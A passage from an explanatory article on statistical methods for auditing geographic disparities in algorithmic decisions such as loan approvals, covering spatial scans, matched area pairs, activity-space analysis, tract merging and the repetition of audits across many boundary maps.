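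The scan's most basic limit is that it looks for differences between places and uses no data on race. Suppose an auditor applies it to the earlier ring of eight blocks, each with 1,000 people. Blocks 4 and 8, where the system flags 10% of people, would stand out most, followed by blocks 2 and 6, where it flags 30%. The scan would correctly show that the system treats places differently, without the false correlations of maps A and B, but it would not show that all four blocks are 50% minority. Saxena and colleagues criticise this approach for ignoring legally protected groups.

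The Medical College of Wisconsin's *Breast Cancer, Race and Place Project* uses a simpler moving window to study housing discrimination and breast cancer. For each place, it compares the odds of a mortgage denial inside a local window with the odds in the rest of the metropolitan area. Each window must contain at least four denials and four approvals. That is enough to draw a map, but not enough to make every point on it reliable. In a window with only eight applications, the 95% margin runs from a quarter of the estimated odds to four times the estimate.

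### Comparing pairs of similar areas

A later variant brings race and legitimate explanations back into the test. *Legally-Compliant Spatial Fairness Framework* (Saxena, Mathur and Shahabi, 2025) compares areas with each other instead of with the rest of the map. As Lettich and colleagues describe it, the method has three steps:

1. For each cell of each grid, summarise the protected characteristic of the people there, such as race, and separately their other characteristics, such as income.
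2. Find pairs of cells that are similar in the other characteristics but differ in the protected one.
3. Use a modified scan statistic to test whether outcomes differ within each pair.

If a mostly Black cell and a mostly white cell have similar incomes and debts but approval rates of 60% and 70%, the gap is better evidence of racial disparity than a low approval rate by itself. But this still compares areas, so it can't show how the lender treats Black and white neighbours.

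The results depend on how the auditor defines "similar". Requiring a close match on ten characteristics may leave hardly any pairs, while matching only on income may pair places that differ in important ways. Lettich and colleagues note that choosing the similarity measure can require detailed knowledge of the field. They also point out that the paper did not measure how often the method detects a real disparity.

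Their strongest criticism is that someone can still hide unfair outcomes by merging an affected area with its neighbours. Suppose a neighbourhood with 1,000 applicants is 90% Black and has an approval rate of 50%. The surrounding area has 4,000 applicants, is 10% Black and has an approval rate of 70%. A cell that covers both is 26% Black and has an approval rate of 66%. If the auditor compares this cell with other places that have a 70% approval rate, the merger shrinks the gap from 20 points to 4. The cell's racial makeup may also be too similar to that of those places to qualify for a comparison, in which case the auditor never tests it.

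The original scan has the same weakness if its candidate regions are too large or badly placed. In an example from Lettich and colleagues, a classifier refuses 28 of 52 people (54%), but the refusal rate in one small spot is 90%. When they cut the map in half, the half containing the spot has a rate of 57%, close to the overall rate. Cutting the map into four strips reveals the spot when the strips run in one direction but not in the other. Small, overlapping regions are less likely to miss such a spot, but they require more computation and raise the threshold for significance.

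### All the places a person goes

The methods described so far give each person one location, usually their home, but as Kwan pointed out, people encounter many things away from where they live. Lettich and colleagues extend the scan to a person's activity space, the set of places where they regularly spend time. They imagine a lender that approves only 40% of people who regularly visit a certain place of worship, a discount supermarket and a particular residential block, compared with 60% of everyone else. An audit that used one address per person would not reveal this group.

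The method needs a model's output for each person and a record of that person's movements:

1. Find each person's stops. In the tests, a stop meant staying within 50 metres of a point for at least 10 minutes.
2. Lay several grids over the map. The researchers used 40, with cells from 50 to 1,000 metres wide and five positions for each size.
3. For each grid, rank the cells by the number of days on which the person stopped there, and keep the top eight.
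4. List every combination of cells that appears in at least one person's top eight.
5. Use the scan statistic to compare the people who share each combination with everyone else. To test significance, shuffle the outcomes among people 999 times.

One person can contribute up to 255 combinations per grid, so the number of tests grows quickly. The cells in a combination do not have to be adjacent.

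No suitable real data exist, according to the researchers, so they used a simulator to create ten days of movements for 100,000 people in a part of Atlanta less than five kilometres across. They then chose groups who shared certain places and changed the outcomes of those groups. Each row of this table covers 1,000 datasets, with results from all 40 grids combined:

| Size of affected group | Gap in outcome rate | Datasets where the method found a disparity | Affected people it identified | Identified people who were affected |
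|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20 points | 45% | 67% | 60% |
| 400 | 30 points | 94% | 82% | 35% |
| 400 | 40 points | 99.8% | 93% | 19% |
| 400 | 60 points | 100% | 99% | 7% |
| 200 | 40 points | 90% | 77% | 38% |

(The last two columns cover only the datasets where the method found a disparity.)

The method detects large gaps well but often misses moderate ones. It would miss the imagined lender's 20-point gap more than half the time if the gap affected 400 people in 100,000. Many disparities that audits report are smaller than 20 points, although they usually affect far more people.

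Identifying the people affected is harder. With a gap of 40 points, the method typically flagged about 1,900 people, including 370 of the 400 affected. As the gap grows, a smaller share of the people flagged are affected, because combinations that only partly overlap with the affected places also look significant. Grids with cells of 400 to 800 metres were generally best at detecting a disparity, while cells of 50 to 200 metres were better at showing where it was. The researchers therefore advise combining all grids to check whether a disparity exists, then using coarse grids to find the general area and fine ones to narrow it down.

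These results come entirely from synthetic data. The simulated people follow regular routines, and every test dataset contained a disparity, so the experiments don't show how often the method raises a false alarm. The shuffling test is meant to limit false alarms to 1%, but clusters of similar outcomes with an innocent cause could push the rate higher, as they can with the original scan. Real movement data would also have gaps. Saxena and colleagues note that data from mobile apps can under-represent some groups because phone type and app use vary with age and social status.

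### Merging tracts until their estimates are reliable

Spielman and Folch developed software that deals with sampling error in the population data by merging neighbouring tracts only as far as necessary to make their ACS estimates reliable. The auditor chooses the variables and a limit for the coefficient of variation, which is the standard error divided by the estimate. A common limit is 0.12. A tract with an estimated Black share of 46% and a margin of error of 10 points has a coefficient of 0.13, slightly above that limit.

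The software builds regions in two stages:

1. It picks a tract at random and adds neighbouring tracts until every variable meets the limit, then starts again from another unassigned tract. Leftover tracts join existing regions. After many attempts, it keeps the map with the most regions.
2. It moves tracts between neighbouring regions, one at a time, to make each region more uniform while still meeting the limit.

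If $a_{ij}$ is the value of variable $j$ in tract $i$, and $\bar a_{kj}$ its average in region $k$, the second stage tries to minimise

$$\sum_k\sum_{i\in k}\sum_j (a_{ij}-\bar a_{kj})^2,$$

after putting all the variables on a common scale. This reduces the variation that averaging discards, so similar tracts tend to stay together.

In the Chicago metropolitan area, only 78 of 2,210 tracts met the 0.12 limit for all five variables in a test on poverty, employment and housing costs. The software merged the tracts into 256 regions, with 8.6 tracts each on average. Other limits gave very different maps:

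| Limit | Regions | Tracts per region | Tract values within their margin of error of the region's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 51 | 43.2 | 78.5% |
| 0.10 | 193 | 11.4 | 82.3% |
| 0.20 | 639 | 3.4 | 87.5% |
| 0.40 | 1,573 | 1.4 | 92.5% |

Spielman and Folch use the last column to argue that merging usually sacrifices little information. But the less precise a tract's estimate is, the more easily a regional average counts as matching it. In one Chicago tract, homeowners spent an estimated 63.3% of their income on housing, with a margin of error of 114.5 points, so almost any regional average would count as a match. The column shows that merging rarely contradicts the survey, but real differences between neighbourhoods may still have been lost.

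The loss of detail is also uneven, because the tracts with the least reliable estimates, often in poor areas, need the most merging.

Auditors can limit the loss of geographic detail by including only the variables they need. The Chicago tracts formed 2,021 regions with employment alone, 923 after adding two poverty measures and homeowners' housing costs, and 256 after also adding renters' housing costs. *Exploring the Spatial Determinants of Late HIV Diagnosis in Texas* makes this trade of geographic detail for precision in an area that includes Texas's five largest cities.

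Merging tracts doesn't solve the MAUP by itself, because it produces another single map. It can make the problem worse if an auditor looks at the outcomes and then picks the map with the most striking result. Because each run of the software starts from random tracts, it gives somewhat different regions. An auditor could keep a hundred maps that meet the limit and repeat the audit on all of them.

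Regions designed to bring out differences will tend to show larger ones, as England's small areas do. In *Demand-oriented regionalization with local data*, regions based on local data separated areas of high and low flood risk better than census tracts did. That is useful for planning flood defences, but in an audit, the auditor should draw regions without using the system's outcomes. Otherwise, part of the measured disparity will come from how the regions were drawn.

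### Running the same audit on many maps

The simplest approach needs no new statistic. Saxena and colleagues recommend repeating a fairness analysis with several plausible boundaries and scales, and reporting how the results vary. Their position paper sets out the principle, which an auditor could apply as follows:

1. Choose the measure, such as a regression slope, and list the maps before looking at any results.
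2. Include areas that mean something to the system or its users, such as ZIP codes for an insurer, along with block groups and tracts.
3. Create more maps by merging neighbouring tracts at random, as Openshaw and Taylor did with Iowa's counties.
4. Recalculate outcomes and demographics for each map, adding up counts before calculating rates.
5. Report the results separately for each scale, with the size of the disparity and not only its significance.

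Suppose an audit of loan approvals gives these results:

| Areas | Maps | Change in approval rate for a 10-point rise in Black share |
|---|---|---|
| Block groups | 1 | −2.8 points |
| Tracts | 1 | −3.1 points |
| Random pairs of neighbouring tracts | 1,000 | −3.3 points on average; 90% of maps between −3.7 and −2.9 |
| ZIP code areas | 1 | −1.2 points |

The disparity clearly doesn't depend on the exact tract boundaries. The smaller figure for ZIP codes needs an explanation, such as an error in converting the data or a policy that works differently at that scale. Leaving out the last row would make the results look more consistent but hide the most informative one.

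When an auditor measures a disparity on many randomly drawn maps, the middle 90% of the results is a better summary than the full range. The full range keeps widening as the auditor draws more maps, and a company and its critics could each quote the end that suits them. Either range reflects only the choice of boundaries and leaves out errors in the population data, so it isn't a confidence interval.

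An audit's results can vary little from map to map and still lead to a wrong conclusion about people. In the earlier example of Goodman's regression, merged tracts would fall on the same straight line as the original ones, so every map would give a gap of 20 points instead of the true 7.2. Re-running the audit with different boundaries can show that a result depends on them, but it can't correct an assumption made in every run.

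*Geospatial Disparities* studies a model that estimates property prices in Paris. It tests how the level of aggregation affects the results, because no level is universally accepted.

### What data each method needs

The methods differ most in the data they require:

| Method | Data on the system | Data on people or places |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging over many maps | Outcome and location of each case, plus the correct answer if the measure is accuracy | None |
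| Spatial scan | Outcome and location of each case, or counts for small areas | None |
| Pairs of similar areas | As for the scan | Race and legitimate factors for the people in each cell |
| Activity spaces | Outcome for each person | Each person's movements over days or weeks |
| Merging tracts | Outcomes by tract or smaller area | ACS estimates and margins of error |
| Re-running on many maps | Outcomes by small area | Demographics for each area |

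A scan needs individual outcomes with their locations. The company running a system usually has these records, and a regulator may be able to demand them, but outside auditors rarely have them. The Markup had exact locations for PredPol's predictions only because Gizmodo found them on an unsecured server. Mortgages are an exception because American law requires lenders to publish their decisions by tract.

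Activity spaces are harder to use. Hardly anyone outside a phone or advertising company has suitable movement data, and linking those data to loan decisions would create a serious privacy risk. For now, the method is mainly useful for showing what an audit by home address could miss.

An outside auditor who has only tract-level outcomes can merge tracts and repeat the analysis on larger areas. If the auditor knows both the approval rate and the number of decisions in each tract, they can also run a scan, because the likelihood ratio needs only counts. The mortgage test by Sacharidis and colleagues in effect used tract counts, because all applications from a tract had the same location. An auditor with a single price per ZIP code, as in ProPublica's study of car insurance, has far fewer options, because no method can recover differences within a ZIP code from one number.

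A company that refuses to release addresses could still allow a useful audit by publishing the number of decisions and approvals in each block group. Where those numbers are small enough to identify someone, it could combine neighbouring block groups and list the ones it combined, so that auditors know where detail is missing.
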